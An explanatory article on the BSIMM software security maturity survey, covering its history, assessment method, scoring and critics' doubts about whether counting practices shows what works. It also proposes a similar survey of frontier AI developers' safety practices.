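# Descriptive surveys of AI developers' safety practices

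## How software security began to survey what firms do

A descriptive practice survey records what organisations do in some line of work. Researchers list specific practices, find out which organisations carry out each one, and publish the counts so that any organisation can compare itself with the rest. The Building Security In Maturity Model, or BSIMM (pronounced "bee simm"), has done this since 2008 for software security, the work of keeping exploitable flaws out of programs. Anyone who wants to survey the safety work of AI companies in the same way can learn from its sixteen editions.

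The unit of the survey is the activity, a specific practice that an assessor gathering evidence can mark as present or absent. In *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM) Version 9* (2018), McGraw, Migues and West found that 105 of 120 firms performed one such activity, paying outside specialists to attack a program in search of flaws. They found another, a bug bounty (a standing reward for outsiders who report flaws), at 13 firms.

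A descriptive model lists practices that its authors saw organisations use, without claiming that anybody should adopt them, while a prescriptive model lists practices that its authors say organisations should adopt. For example, reporting that 12 of the 40 houses on a street have a robot vacuum cleaner is descriptive, while saying "Every house must have a robot vacuum cleaner" is prescriptive. The example comes from the BSIMM team, by way of *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM) compared to Software Assurance Maturity Model* from OWASP, a non-profit community for software security. The count helps a householder decide whether to buy a robot vacuum cleaner, but it does not show that the 12 houses are any cleaner.

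The same caution applies to maturity, a measure of how developed an organisation's practices are on a given scale. A company can score high on maturity and still ship an unsafe product.

### Grading organisations by how they work

Maturity models came into software from American defence work. In November 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, began building a framework to help organisations improve how they wrote software. *The Capability Maturity Model for Software*, by Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, describes the five levels that resulted. The lowest is Initial, where a project succeeds only if it happens to have exceptional people. Repeatable, Defined and Managed follow, and the highest is Optimizing, where the whole organisation keeps measuring and improving its process. Paulk and colleagues define process maturity as the extent to which a process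 is "explicitly defined, managed, measured, controlled, and effective", and they call skipping a level counterproductive. A trained team could use the scale to help an organisation improve or to identify contractors qualified for a job.

This model was prescriptive from the start. Watts Humphrey, who devised its five levels, recalled in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 20* that they grew out of a hundred-item list of what good software teams "ought to do". He thought people had mistaken the purpose of the levels, which was to motivate people to think about how they worked. He considered it an error to refine the levels into an ever more precise measurement, and said the model had "gotten way away from" its original purpose.

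The institute published the full model in 1991 and a revision in 1993. In a later history, Paulk wrote that work on a second version stopped in 1997 in favour of a broader successor, CMMI, and that the original inspired various other maturity models.

### Three methods in 2006

Software companies used to attack the finished product, or wait for someone else to, and then patch the flaws that were found. *Secure Software Lifecycle* (Williams, 2021) traces the shift away from this practice to the early 2000s, when attackers singled out Microsoft and the research firm Gartner advised companies to stop using Microsoft's web server. In January 2002, Bill Gates sent all Microsoft employees a memo that made "trustworthy computing" the highest priority. The company delayed a server release for a security review and then rebuilt its development process.

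By 2006 firms could choose among three competing methods in which experts prescribed how to build secure software. Microsoft's was the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which Michael Howard and Steve Lipner turned into a book that year. Gary McGraw of the consultancy Cigital published a rival book built around seven practices, the Touchpoints. The third method, CLASP, came from a company named Secure Software, which was giving it away by 2005, according to ADTmag's *CLASP process helps developers integrate security* (2005). The company later donated it to OWASP.

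CLASP, SDL and Touchpoints gave firms much the same advice. De Win (2007), in *CLASP, SDL and Touchpoints compared*, compared them activity by activity and concluded that they could be mapped onto each other. CLASP, with 24 activities, had the widest scope and was probably the heaviest to apply. In 2009, McGraw, Chess and Migues, in *The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, likened the three methods, one of which was McGraw's own, to religions, with "charismatic leaders, articles of faith, and some basic best practices".

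A security manager could not use any of them to judge how much to spend or on what. Jacob West, who later became a BSIMM author, recalled in the 2018 edition by McGraw and colleagues that most firms aware of the problem did not know whether they were spending too much or too little, or on the right things. Microsoft's guidance was too closely tied to how Microsoft wrote software for a bank to measure itself against. Some pioneers compared notes privately, in small circles that were hard to join.

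### Nine firms and 110 activities

McGraw and Brian Chess, chief scientist at the security-tool maker Fortify Software, announced their approach before they had collected the data. *A Software Security Framework* described building a maturity model for software security either "by pondering what organizations should do" or by understanding what a set of organisations had already done successfully. McGraw and Chess chose the second approach. At that point they knew of at least twenty large security programmes and had arranged ten interviews. When they launched the model in March 2009, they knew of at least 35 and had studied nine.

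The authors first wrote the framework from their own knowledge of the field. It had four domains (governance, intelligence, development "touchpoints" and deployment), each with three practice areas, such as training or code review. Together with Sammy Migues of Cigital, they then held in-person interviews with the nine executives who ran the programmes. They turned the answers into a bullet list for each practice area, grouped similar items into activities, and sorted the activities into three levels from straightforward to advanced. Finally, they drew up a scorecard for each firm, recording which activities it carried out, and asked the firm to review it.

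An activity could enter the model only if the authors had observed it in at least one firm. This rule produced a list of 110 activities. Only ten appeared in all nine firms, including a written security policy, awareness training and the use of outside penetration testers. The rule keeps out wishful thinking, but it also keeps out good practices that nobody has yet adopted, so the list would not show a gap common to all nine firms. The rule did not apply to the framework itself, because the framework came before the interviews.

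The authors chose the nine firms from 35 organisations whose programmes they considered the most successful in the world, according to RCPmag's *First Data-Based Security Maturity Model Released*, so the nine were not a sample of the industry. Seven agreed to be named: Adobe, the Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, EMC, Google, Microsoft, Qualcomm and Wells Fargo. The other two were financial firms. *Building Security In Maturity Model*, a set of slides from August 2009 (McGraw and Chess, 2009), reported that the median firm had 5,000 developers and the smallest had 450, and that the programmes were on average five years and four months old. Migues told RCPmag that the authors did not know how the model applied to smaller companies. Humphrey had faced the same question about the Capability Maturity Model, and nobody could answer it in that case either.

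McGraw advised most firms against attempting all 110 activities: "Just do what's smart." Microsoft's Steve Lipner said that his company did virtually all of them and that the SDL covered about three-quarters. This overlap is unsurprising because some of the programmes that McGraw and Chess knew followed the SDL, the Touchpoints or CLASP. Anyone recording what leading firms did was bound to find a good deal of expert advice that those firms had already taken.

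### The prescriptive model next door

Pravir Chandra, who had led the CLASP project, wrote another model in 2009, the Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM). It now belongs to OWASP, whose *About SAMM* describes it as "a prescriptive, community-driven framework". The current version has fifteen practice areas in five groups, according to OWASP's *The Model*. Each area has three levels above zero, running from ad hoc efforts to mastery at scale. A firm chooses its own target level in each area, which need not be the highest, and can assess itself or hire a consultant.

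A level in SAMM therefore measures how well and how widely a firm carries out a practice, while a level in BSIMM, at least by the eleventh edition, reflects only how common an activity is among firms, with level 1 the most common and level 3 the least.

Accounts of how BSIMM and SAMM are related do not quite agree. McGraw and colleagues wrote in 2009 that they had started with their framework and "a blank slate". According to OWASP, both models are based on OpenSAMM, Chandra's original. Williams, whose text McGraw helped review, writes that BSIMM's founders adapted an early version of SAMM to create BSIMM's structure. The layouts support this. Early SAMM also had four groups of three practice areas, and in both models the governance group consists of strategy and metrics, policy and compliance, and training or education. The founders probably borrowed the categories and filled them in from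 the interviews. The borrowed categories still matter in a survey, because they influence what the interviewer thinks to ask about.

Measurement did not replace expert advice to firms, although the founders presented their work as a change of era, from alchemy to chemistry. Microsoft kept developing the SDL, OWASP released a second version of SAMM, and CMMI reached a third version in 2023. The two kinds of model have also borrowed from each other. SAMM's volunteers have been collecting benchmark data so that users can compare their scores. In 2018, BSIMM offered mild advice by identifying the most common activity in each of its twelve practice areas and suggesting that firms consider those activities "particularly carefully".

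Rules from governments and industry bodies remain prescriptive too. Williams notes that both increasingly impose security standards, either by law or as a condition of becoming a supplier. The payment card industry, for example, has twelve requirements for every organisation that handles cards. Williams worries that firms will focus on complying with such standards and neglect their most dangerous flaws.

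Such rules also change what a descriptive survey finds. In February 2026 Black Duck, the security company that now owns BSIMM, released the sixteenth edition, BSIMM16 (Black Duck, 2026). It reported that nearly 30% more organisations were producing software bills of materials, which list the components inside a program, and attributed this to transparency requirements. It also reported that efforts to streamline vulnerability disclosure had grown by more than 40%, and credited the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act and demands from the US government. The assessments can establish these increases, but the causes are Black Duck's interpretation. If that interpretation is right, part of what BSIMM counts as common practice is compliance with outside requirements.

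### BSIMM's growth and its owners

BSIMM16 counts together the current scorecards of 111 organisations, which make up its data pool. The pool grew quickly at first, from nine firms to thirty in the second edition (McGraw, Chess and colleagues, *BSIMM2*) and 51 in the fourth (Waters, 2012, *BSIMM Enterprise Security Model Grows with More Real-World Data*). It stood at 120 in 2018 and at 130 in the eleventh edition, and has shrunk since. The fifteenth edition had 121, according to *bsimm maturity model*, the page on which Black Duck offers its assessments.

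The pool can shrink without any firm withdrawing, because BSIMM discards old scorecards (in 2018 the limit was 42 months) and the number falls whenever more firms age out than join. By 2018 it had assessed 167 firms in all but was counting only 120. The list of activities grew from 110 to 116 in 2018 and stood at 128 in the fifteenth edition. BSIMM16 is the first edition to leave the framework's structure unchanged.

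The survey has changed hands twice. Synopsys completed its purchase of Cigital in November 2016 (Synopsys, 2016). In October 2024, the investment firms Clearlake and Francisco Partners bought Synopsys's software security division in a deal that Clearlake (2024) valued at up to $2.1 billion, and renamed it Black Duck Software. Clearlake still backed the company in December 2026 (Black Duck, 2026). McGraw writes in *BSIMM* that his direct involvement ended with the ninth edition.

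All of BSIMM's owners have been businesses that sell security products or services, and its data come from the assessments they sell. The firms that agreed to be named in the 2018 edition included Synopsys's own software security division.

### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train some of the world's most capable AI models. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or escaping human control. Each developer writes its own framework in its own terms, which leaves outsiders roughly where security managers were in 2006. Legislators deciding what to require would like to know which practices are already common and which only one company has managed. Customers and investors want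 to know who does more, and safety staff inside a company can argue for a bigger budget if they can show that competitors already do the work. Safety frameworks are of limited use for any of this because they set out what companies intend to do, and comparing what companies actually do requires collecting that information separately.

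## How a software security assessment is carried out

A BSIMM assessment takes one consultant about a month of work and includes about 20 interviews, according to *Infiltrating Security into Development* by Weir, Migues and colleagues. At the end, the firm has a scorecard with a yes or no for every activity on BSIMM's list. The ninth edition, BSIMM9, had 116 activities, and McGraw and colleagues published a description and a count for each.

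### A common set of headings

Two firms can do the same security work under different names and in different departments, so an assessor needs categories that fit both. BSIMM's framework provides four domains and twelve practice areas, which have stayed the same since 2009 while the activities within them have changed.

| Domain | What it covers | Practice areas, with number of activities in BSIMM9 |
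|---|---|---|
| Governance | Organising, managing and measuring the security programme | Strategy and metrics (11), compliance and policy (11), training (12) |
| Intelligence | Collecting knowledge that the whole firm can use | Attack models (10), security features and design (7), standards and requirements (10) |
| Touchpoints | Checking particular pieces of software as developers build them | Architecture analysis (9), code review (11), security testing (9) |
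| Deployment | Protecting and maintaining software once it is running | Penetration testing (7), software environment (10), configuration and vulnerability management (9) |

The practice areas differ in size, so a firm's total score gives more weight to training than to penetration testing.

BSIMM assesses only firms that have a software security group, an internal team that runs the security programme. Half of these groups in BSIMM9 had five people or fewer, while the median firm had 900 developers. Requiring a group gives the assessor somebody to start with, but the counts therefore cover only firms that have already assigned staff to software security.

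### The interviews

For the first edition, the founders interviewed only the executive in charge of each programme. Assessors now talk to the head of the security group, some of its members, a sample of people whose jobs include security work, and a sample of people whose jobs the security rules affect. Developers are more likely than the head of the group to know whether anyone follows the policy.

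Assessors ask open-ended questions instead of reading out the list of activities, then sort what they learn into the framework, as McGraw explained in an interview for the Software Engineering Institute's *Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM)* (2016). An assessor who wants to know whether a firm enforces security checks might ask what happened the last time someone found a serious flaw in a product that was nearly ready. This lets people describe their work in their own terms without showing them which answer earns a point. McGraw, Chess and Migues, in *Software [In]security*, had warned in 2009 against going down the list, because some firms claimed to have long done things that they had only just heard of, and recommended using an experienced interviewer.

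McGraw and colleagues described BSIMM9 as resting on in-person interviews. Black Duck now lists "evidence gathering" alongside the interviews.

One division of a large company may work very differently from another, so assessors have to decide which parts to assess. In 35 of the first 167 firms, they looked at one or more business units as well as the central security group. Some of these firms received a single combined scorecard and others received several. Each firm appears only once in the published counts, however many units were assessed.

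### Deciding whether an activity is present

Every activity has a label, a title and a paragraph of description. Take SM2.2, a level-2 activity in strategy and metrics. BSIMM9 prints it as "[SM2.2: 42] Enforce gates with measurements and track exceptions", where 42 is the number of firms, out of 120, that did it. A gate is a checkpoint that software has to pass on its way to release. For the activity to count as present:

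- the gates must apply to every software project
- a project must either meet a set standard or obtain a waiver
- the security group must keep track of the waivers.

For example, a firm might require every project to go through code review and fix any critical flaws before release. A firm that automatically grants waivers gets no credit, because "a revolving door or a rubber stamp exception process does not count".

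A firm gets credit for an easier activity, SM1.4, by choosing where the gates will go and starting to collect the information needed for a decision, such as security test results, even if it never stops a release. In BSIMM9, 101 firms did this, so at least 59 firms had gates that they did not enforce to the standard of SM2.2. A survey with only the question "Do you have security gates?" would not have distinguished these firms from those that met the standard.

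Many other descriptions set a similar threshold. A security process counts only if the firm has published it, at least internally. An emergency procedure for fixing software under attack does not count if the firm has only rehearsed it. Anyone who accepts a known security risk has to document that with a signature, a form or something similar.

These conditions limit the role of judgement but do not remove it. Two members of Weir and colleagues' team independently sorted BSIMM's activities, recording whether developers carry out each activity and whether it prevents, detects or responds to flaws. Their first attempt reached a kappa of only 0.51, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They found that some descriptions were unclear about who does the work. After discussing their differences and agreeing on rules, they reached 0.89 on a second attempt.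 Assessing firms is a different task from classifying activities, but assessors read the same descriptions and probably need the same kind of discussion.

A "yes" also does not show how well the firm does something or when it started. To study which activities firms adopt first, Weir and colleagues could therefore use only the 70 firms, out of 211, that had been assessed more than once. They looked for activities that were missing in the first assessment and present in a later one.

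### The scorecard and the firm's review

The assessor puts a 1 beside each activity the firm carries out and leaves the others blank. Each activity is listed with the number of firms in the data pool that do it. *Four Software Security Findings* (McGraw, 2015) called this the "high-resolution" way to score a firm.

BSIMM9 includes a scorecard for an invented company, FakeFirm, which does 37 of the 116 activities. The 120 real firms averaged 34, with scores from 5 to 79. FakeFirm does the most common activity in seven of the twelve practice areas but not in the other five. For instance, it has not worked out its obligations for handling personal data, which 101 of the real firms had done. McGraw and colleagues advise such a firm to consider whether it needs the five missing activities.

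The founders asked each of the first nine firms to review its scorecard. A firm is well placed to notice if an assessor misunderstood an answer or never heard about a team that does the work. The review is a weaker check against scores that are too high, since a firm has more reason to point out a missing 1 than an undeserved 1.

Clients also receive a report on their strong and weak areas, and a chart to show to executives.

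### What BSIMM keeps private

BSIMM's owners keep each firm's scorecard confidential and publish only the number of firms that carry out each activity. A scorecard shows a firm's gaps, and few security chiefs would talk frankly about those if customers or attackers could read it. Firms can also decline to be named as participants. In BSIMM9, 70 of the 120 agreed to be named.

McGraw and colleagues publish separate counts for an industry only when it has enough firms "to guarantee anonymity". The smallest groups reported separately in BSIMM9 were insurance and retail, with ten firms each. Telecommunications, security and energy had fewer participants and got no separate figures. In 2009, the founders charted the average scores of a smaller group, four software makers, and named all four. Any member of a group that size can use its own score to work out the average of the other three, a problem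 that becomes pressing in a field with only a few companies.

Combining the results of ten firms does not always conceal each firm's answer. All ten retailers in BSIMM9 used outside penetration testers, so anyone who knew that a company was in that group also knew that it used them.

The raw data are also private, and Weir and colleagues had to sign non-disclosure agreements to use them. They could not release even an anonymised version, because the reports name many participants and a reader might match a company to its record. They acknowledge that nobody can therefore independently verify their calculations. Outsiders cannot verify BSIMM's published counts either.

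### How activities move, arrive and disappear

BSIMM now sorts activities into its three levels only by how common they are. BSIMM9 still described the levels partly by difficulty, from "straightforward and simple" at level 1 to "rocket science" at level 3.

BSIMM moves an activity to another level when the number of firms doing it no longer fits its current level. It looks for outliers and chooses moves that reduce the standard deviation within levels, a measure of how widely the counts spread around their average. For example, BSIMM9 moved the activity of choosing security metrics and using them to set budgets from level 2 to level 3. Eighteen firms did this, while the other four level-2 activities in strategy and metrics had counts of 47, 44, 42 and 39. Removing it lowered the standard deviation at level 2 from 10.3 to 2.9. Adding it to the two activities already at level 3, which had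 counts of 15 and 7, raised the standard deviation there only from 4.0 to 4.6.

When an activity changes level, the authors give it a new label and never reuse the old one. The budget activity, for example, began as SM1.5 in the first edition and became SM2.5 in the third and SM3.3 in the ninth. Readers can therefore directly compare the counts for any label that appears in two editions. If a label is missing from a later edition, the activity was moved or deleted.

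Activities also move towards level 1 as they spread. Running applications in containers, a way of packaging software that can help to isolate it, was at level 3 in BSIMM9, when 11 of 120 firms did it for security reasons. It later moved to level 2, and by the fifteenth edition 64 of 121 firms did it. Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023) moved five activities to different levels because they were appearing more often, and two others because they were not growing as fast as common activities in the same practice area.

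The founders' rule was to admit only activities they had observed, yet three activities entered BSIMM9 with a count of zero, probably because the scorecards in the pool were older than the activities and no assessor had been looking for them. One of the three was keeping a bill of materials for software in use. VentureBeat reported that the count for this activity rose from 3 to 14 in the two years to the twelfth edition, and took this as a sign that many organisations had recognised the need. That may be right, but some of the rise could have come from new assessments replacing scorecards that had no place for the activity, so growth in the first few years after an activity joins the list is weak evidence of a trend.

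BSIMM can drop an activity that has died out, but there is reason to wait, because activities sometimes recover. By BSIMM7, no firm in the pool was feeding the results of design reviews back into standard designs. BSIMM kept the activity, which was found at 2 firms in BSIMM9 and 8 in BSIMM15. BSIMM9 also predicted that recruiting security enthusiasts through training courses, then done at 3 firms, was "going extinct". The count under that label had reached 9 by BSIMM15.

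### Why old scorecards expire

A scorecard describes a firm at one moment, and a security programme can change a lot in a few years. The fifth edition of BSIMM therefore introduced an age limit on data, which was later tightened. In BSIMM9, the 42-month limit removed 11 firms, while 22 new ones joined. BSIMM14 added 23 firms and dropped 23 others whose data was too old. A firm that wants to stay in the pool must be assessed again, so the rule keeps the data recent and also brings BSIMM's owner repeat business.

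The count for an activity can change from one edition to the next because firms change what they do or because different firms are in the pool. To separate the two, BSIMM9 compares firms that have been assessed more than once. A small change in the total can still hide many changes at individual firms. Among 42 such firms, the number that tracked their compliance controls rose by only two between the first and second assessments, although the activity was new at nine firms.

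### A worked example

A hypothetical firm does all four level-1 activities in strategy and metrics, none of the four at level 2 and one of the three at level 3. Its level-3 activity is an external marketing programme, in which security staff promote the firm's security work through papers, blogs or conference talks. The table compares the firm with the BSIMM9 pool and two of its industries.

| Activity | Level | The firm | All 120 firms | 50 financial firms | 42 software vendors |
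|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the security process | 1 | Yes | 59% | 72% | 60% |
| Promote security inside the firm | 1 | Yes | 55% | 50% | 67% |
| Educate executives | 1 | Yes | 56% | 60% | 62% |
| Choose gate locations | 1 | Yes | 84% | 94% | 81% |
| Publish security data internally | 2 | No | 39% | 48% | 45% |
| Enforce the gates | 2 | No | 35% | 50% | 29% |
| Build a network of security-minded staff in other teams | 2 | No | 37% | 32% | 40% |
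| Require security sign-off | 2 | No | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| Track all software in one application | 3 | No | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| Market the programme externally | 3 | Yes | 6% | 2% | 12% |
| Use metrics to set budgets | 3 | No | 15% | 24% | 10% |

A firm's high-water mark in a practice area is the highest level at which it carries out any activity, or 0 if it carries out none. This firm's mark is 3, the maximum, though it does only 5 of the 11 activities. A second firm that did all 8 activities at levels 1 and 2 would have a mark of 2. The first firm would look more mature because it gives conference talks, even though the second enforces its gates and requires sign-off before release.

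BSIMM9's FakeFirm has the same pattern in code review. It does three activities at level 1, none at level 2 and one at level 3, so it gets the top mark for doing 4 of the 11 activities.

BSIMM's founders chose the high-water mark because they had "sliced the data many ways" and found it useful and easy to calculate. It would work well if firms had to climb the levels in order, as in the Capability Maturity Model, where a firm at level 3 has already completed the lower levels. BSIMM lets firms skip levels, so a 3 shows only that a firm does at least one uncommon activity. The mark can also rise when a firm has changed nothing. A firm whose only activity in this practice area was using metrics to set budgets would have scored 1 in the first edition, 2 from the third and 3 in the ninth, because BSIMM moved that activity to higher levels. McGraw and colleagues say that the mark gives only a "low-resolution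 feel for maturity".

The choice of measure also changes how the firm compares with the pool. The average firm did 4.3 of the 11 activities, so this firm is only slightly ahead by number of activities, but it is in the top third by high-water mark. Between 18 and 40 of the 120 firms must have reached a mark of 3, because 18 firms did the most common level-3 activity and the counts for the three level-3 activities add up to 40.

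The manager will learn more from the individual rows. The firm does none of the four level-2 activities, while the average firm does 1.4 of them. Whether this looks like a problem depends on the comparison group. If the firm is a bank, half of its peers enforce their gates and nearly half require sign-off, but if it sells software, most of its peers do neither. Enforcing the gates is an obvious next step to consider, because the firm has already chosen where they go, and McGraw and colleagues recommend enforcing gates once most projects know how to pass them. The firm may have good reasons to wait, but the founders advised in 2009 that when a firm differs from everyone else, "it is prudent at least to know why".

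The comparison can also help a manager get funding. McGraw told the Software Engineering Institute that the best business cases he had seen showed the board the firm's first BSIMM score alongside its peers' scores. Directors who saw that they were behind worried about being "the slowest zebra" and asked for a plan. This approach relies on embarrassment, and it works whether or not the missing activities would make the firm's software safer.

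The main chart that clients receive no longer seems to show the high-water mark. An earlier Synopsys datasheet listed a spider chart, which in BSIMM9 plotted the mark for each practice area on a separate spoke. Black Duck's 2025 datasheet, *Building Security in Maturity Model (BSIMM)*, lists a box plot instead, which shows the middle score and how widely firms' scores vary. The plot's scale runs from 0 to 100% and appears to show the share of a practice area's activities that a firm carries out. The example firm would score 45% on that scale.

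A firm that still did five strategy and metrics activities would be below average in the fifteenth edition, where the average firm did 5.7 of the 13. Publishing security data internally, building a network of security-minded staff and requiring sign-off had each spread to more than half of firms. A manager who put these off in 2018 because most firms did not do them would now be in the minority.

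## What the software security data show, and what critics say

The most detailed published analysis of BSIMM's private records is by Weir and colleagues. They studied 322 assessments of 211 companies, dating from 2008 to April 2020 and covering about 675,000 developers. They asked which security practices developers adopt, in what order, and whether the industry was doing more over time.

### Twelve activities that most firms share

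BSIMM listed 121 activities at the time. Weir and colleagues kept the 43 that development teams carry out themselves and excluded those that belong to the central security group or to managers. They sorted the 43 by purpose: 16 prevent flaws from getting into a product, 20 detect flaws already in it, and 7 respond to flaws found after release.

Running enough tests on a large set of records will turn up some striking pattern by luck. To guard against this, the team wrote down five hypotheses in advance and built the analysis software on a scrambled copy of the data before running it on the real records. They also used a stricter threshold than usual, accepting a result only if chance alone would produce it less than 1% of the time.

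The analysis of which activities were popular used only assessments since 2015, because the field changes quickly. Twelve activities appeared in more than half of these assessments.

| Activity | Purpose | Share of assessments since 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the underlying machines and networks | Prevention | 89% |
| Hire outside penetration testers | Detection | 86% |
| Review a product's security features | Detection | 84% |
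| Test how software handles extreme inputs | Detection | 80% |
| Tell developers about bugs found in live software | Response | 78% |
| Track those bugs until someone fixes them | Response | 73% |
| Put penetration test results into the bug-tracking system | Response | 73% |
| Use automated tools alongside manual code review | Detection | 72% |
| Turn compliance rules into software requirements | Prevention | 70% |
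| Be able to change code in an emergency | Response | 69% |
| Base tests on security requirements and features | Detection | 67% |
| Use penetration-testing tools in-house | Detection | 65% |

The next most common activity, keeping an inventory of applications in use, was at 47%, and fifteen of the 43 activities were below 10%. The twelve also tend to occur together. In 92% of the assessments the firm did at least six of them, and in 88% they made up more than half of the firm's developer activities.

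The team studied the order of adoption using the 70 firms with more than one assessment, typically two and a half years apart. For each pair of consecutive assessments, they calculated what share of the activities in the later one were new. A high share means that firms tend to adopt that kind of activity late. The share was 29 percentage points lower for the twelve common activities than for the rest, and 9 points lower for detection than for prevention. Detection and response did not differ measurably.

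Weir and colleagues conclude, based on three forms of analysis, that firms adopt the twelve activities "most often, together, and first". However, these three findings are not independent. If firms seldom drop an activity, the ones they start first will later be the most common, and common activities will often appear together.

Firms do give up some activities. Mandatory code review was among the five activities that reassessed firms most often added and among the five they most often dropped. The team suggests that firms drop such rules as developers take over responsibility from security specialists. An activity could also appear to have been dropped because the second assessor judged a borderline case differently or visited another part of the company.

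### A fall until 2015, then a rise

Two of the five hypotheses were that firms had steadily adopted more prevention and more detection activities between 2008 and 2020, and the data supported neither. The average number of activities fell unevenly until about 2015 and then rose. By 2020, prevention activities had increased by around 100% from their 2015 level and detection activities by around 30%.

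These figures are the study's most quotable, but they need careful interpretation. The baseline is the lowest point on the curve, which makes any later rise look larger. The team also chose this comparison after seeing the data, so the study's precautions against patterns that arise by chance do not cover it. The team acknowledges this and calls the increase "indicative rather than statistically proven".

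The list of activities also changed during the period. BSIMM added three of the sixteen prevention activities in 2018: managing software containers with orchestration tools, securing cloud services, and keeping a bill of materials for software in use. Assessors could not have recorded these in 2015. By the published percentages, they make up about 12% of all the prevention activities recorded since 2015, and all of those records come from the end of the period. Some of the doubling therefore comes from the longer list, though probably not most of it.

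The firms assessed in 2020 were also not the same ones as in 2015. In *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, Weir, Migues and Williams analysed the same assessments for 73 activities that central security groups carry out, and found a similar fall between 2012 and 2016. They suggest that BSIMM's first participants were among the keenest firms and that later ones were less advanced. If they are right, the average could have fallen without any firm doing less.

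A change in the mix of firms could also explain the rise after 2015. Weir and colleagues checked for this using the share of financial firms, the share of software vendors, the number of developers and the size of the security group, and thought the mix might have been steadier after 2015. This is only mildly reassuring, because two banks of the same size can differ greatly in how seriously they take security. Following the same firms through those years would be a better test, but the team used the reassessed firms to study the order of adoption, not to measure the rise.

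### Who took part, and who did the analysis

Every firm in the records was willing to spend money and a good deal of staff time on an assessment. The median firm had 800 developers, and 79% of the firms were in the Americas. Weir and colleagues say the results probably hold for similar firms, meaning medium to large ones with a security group, but that they have no grounds for extending them to others. They add that firms that came back for a second assessment may differ from those that did not. They acknowledge that nobody outside can check their calculations.

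They do not list their own ties to BSIMM among the limits. Two of the four, Sammy Migues and Mike Ware, had carried out BSIMM assessments and worked for Synopsys, which then owned BSIMM and sold the assessments. Their involvement gave the team access to the records and an expert understanding of them. But their employer stood to gain if readers came to see BSIMM as a guide to what they should do.

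### From "most used" to "most valuable"

Weir and colleagues deduce that the twelve activities most firms use are probably also the best value for money, and they advise security staff, teachers and researchers to concentrate on them. They reason that most of the firms are big and prominent, and therefore likely targets for attackers, so their decisions are probably worth copying. The companion article also turns its findings into advice, recommending a "starter pack" of eleven activities for central security groups.

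This argument has some merit. Large companies watch their budgets, so an activity that most of them have kept up for years is unlikely to be worthless. In an earlier survey that Weir and colleagues cite, 115 practitioners also ranked penetration testing among the most cost-effective techniques. But they ranked architectural review among them too, and only 29% of BSIMM assessments since 2015 found firms reviewing the design of their high-risk applications.

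The study itself gives a reason why the most common activities are not always the most valuable. Only two of the twelve common activities are preventive. The team explains that prevention is the hardest kind of work to justify to management because nobody can point to the flaws it avoided. This may be why firms adopt preventive activities later, "even if academic research proves them more cost-effective." If firms put off better investments because they are harder to justify, counting what firms do will not identify the best investments.

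The research behind that remark also supports it less than it seems to. It includes a study of 2,386 healthcare organisations, which found that security investments made before an incident were associated with fewer later failures than investments made afterwards. All of BSIMM's activities are "proactive" in the sense of coming before an incident, as Weir and colleagues note elsewhere, so the study cannot show whether prevention is a better investment than detection.

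BSIMM's founders knew that activities spread for many reasons. In *What Works in Software Security*, McGraw, Chess and Migues reviewed the fifteen activities most common among the first thirty firms and warned that a common activity "is not necessarily something you should adopt". They wrote that external penetration testing "has sex appeal" and that "For whatever reason, security people are enamored with policy." They thought automated code-scanning tools might be popular because they were sold well, because firms hoped a tool would solve the problem for them, or because code review is a good idea.

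They did not always keep to this caution, as the article's title suggests. McGraw told ADTmag (2015) that with so much more data "we understand what firms should be doing". More data gives a more precise count of what firms do, but it cannot show what happened to the firms that did each thing and to those that did not.

### Activities are not outcomes

Critics raised this problem early. In 2009, Brian Chess told them on a mailing list for security practitioners that scepticism was healthy, but that they could criticise only because the founders had explained what they did. Benjamin Tomhave replied that nobody had independently validated the model with similar data.

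A longer argument followed on the same Secure Coding mailing list (2010). Kevin Wall, who worked in a company's software security group, doubted that BSIMM should be called scientific. Wall argued that outsiders could not repeat the measurements, and that comparing companies was of little use unless it led to predictions that came true. McGraw accepted that the first objection was partly valid and that the measurement technique was not foolproof, but maintained that BSIMM at least rested on real data, unlike competing expert methods. To the second, McGraw replied that people running large security programmes were eager to compare themselves with their peers and already found it useful.

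In the same exchange, Steven Christey wished for a link between the data and better security but saw none. McGraw saw none either, and called this a serious issue for any model that measures activities. Christey replied that settling the question would take both data from the developers who adopted a practice and an independent measure of success.

By appealing to usefulness, McGraw answers a different question from the one Wall and Christey asked. A security chief can benefit from knowing what other firms do, for example when asking for a budget, even if all those firms are doing the wrong things.

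A better defence is that security is so hard to measure directly that activities are the next best thing to measure. McGraw wrote in Dark Reading's *Expert* that knowing how software was built, and what security work went into it, may give a better idea of its security properties. A customer choosing between two unfamiliar products would probably want this information. The hypothesis is sensible, but it still needs to be tested.

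No published study appears to have tested whether firms with higher BSIMM scores go on to have fewer vulnerabilities or breaches. More broadly, Morrison's *A Security Practices Evaluation Framework*, which describes the data a software project would need to collect to learn which practices reduce vulnerabilities, states that there is "not yet empirical evidence for which practices work best" in a given setting.

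Outsiders could hardly run the BSIMM test, because they do not know which scorecard belongs to which firm. Even for the companion article, Weir and colleagues withheld the companies' names from co-authors outside Synopsys. BSIMM's owner could run the test by matching scorecards to public records of vulnerabilities and breaches. A simple comparison could easily make good practice look harmful, because large firms do more security activities but also ship more code and attract more attackers, and a firm that looks hard for flaws will report more of them. Researchers would therefore have to compare firms of similar size and type, or the same firm before and after a change.

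They would also face a problem that Stephen de Vries raised on the mailing list in 2014. BSIMM scores a whole organisation, but vulnerabilities occur in particular products, and the team that built a product may not have done the activities its employer gets credit for. Steven (2014), in *BSIMM-V Article in Application Development Times*, replied for Cigital that an organisation should get no credit when only one group does an activity, but confirmed that credit does not mean every team does it. Some teams ignore their firm's requirements, and some firms deliberately save their deeper design reviews for high-risk applications. The latter is reasonable, but in both cases the scorecard does not show which products the activity covered.

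### New practices and root causes

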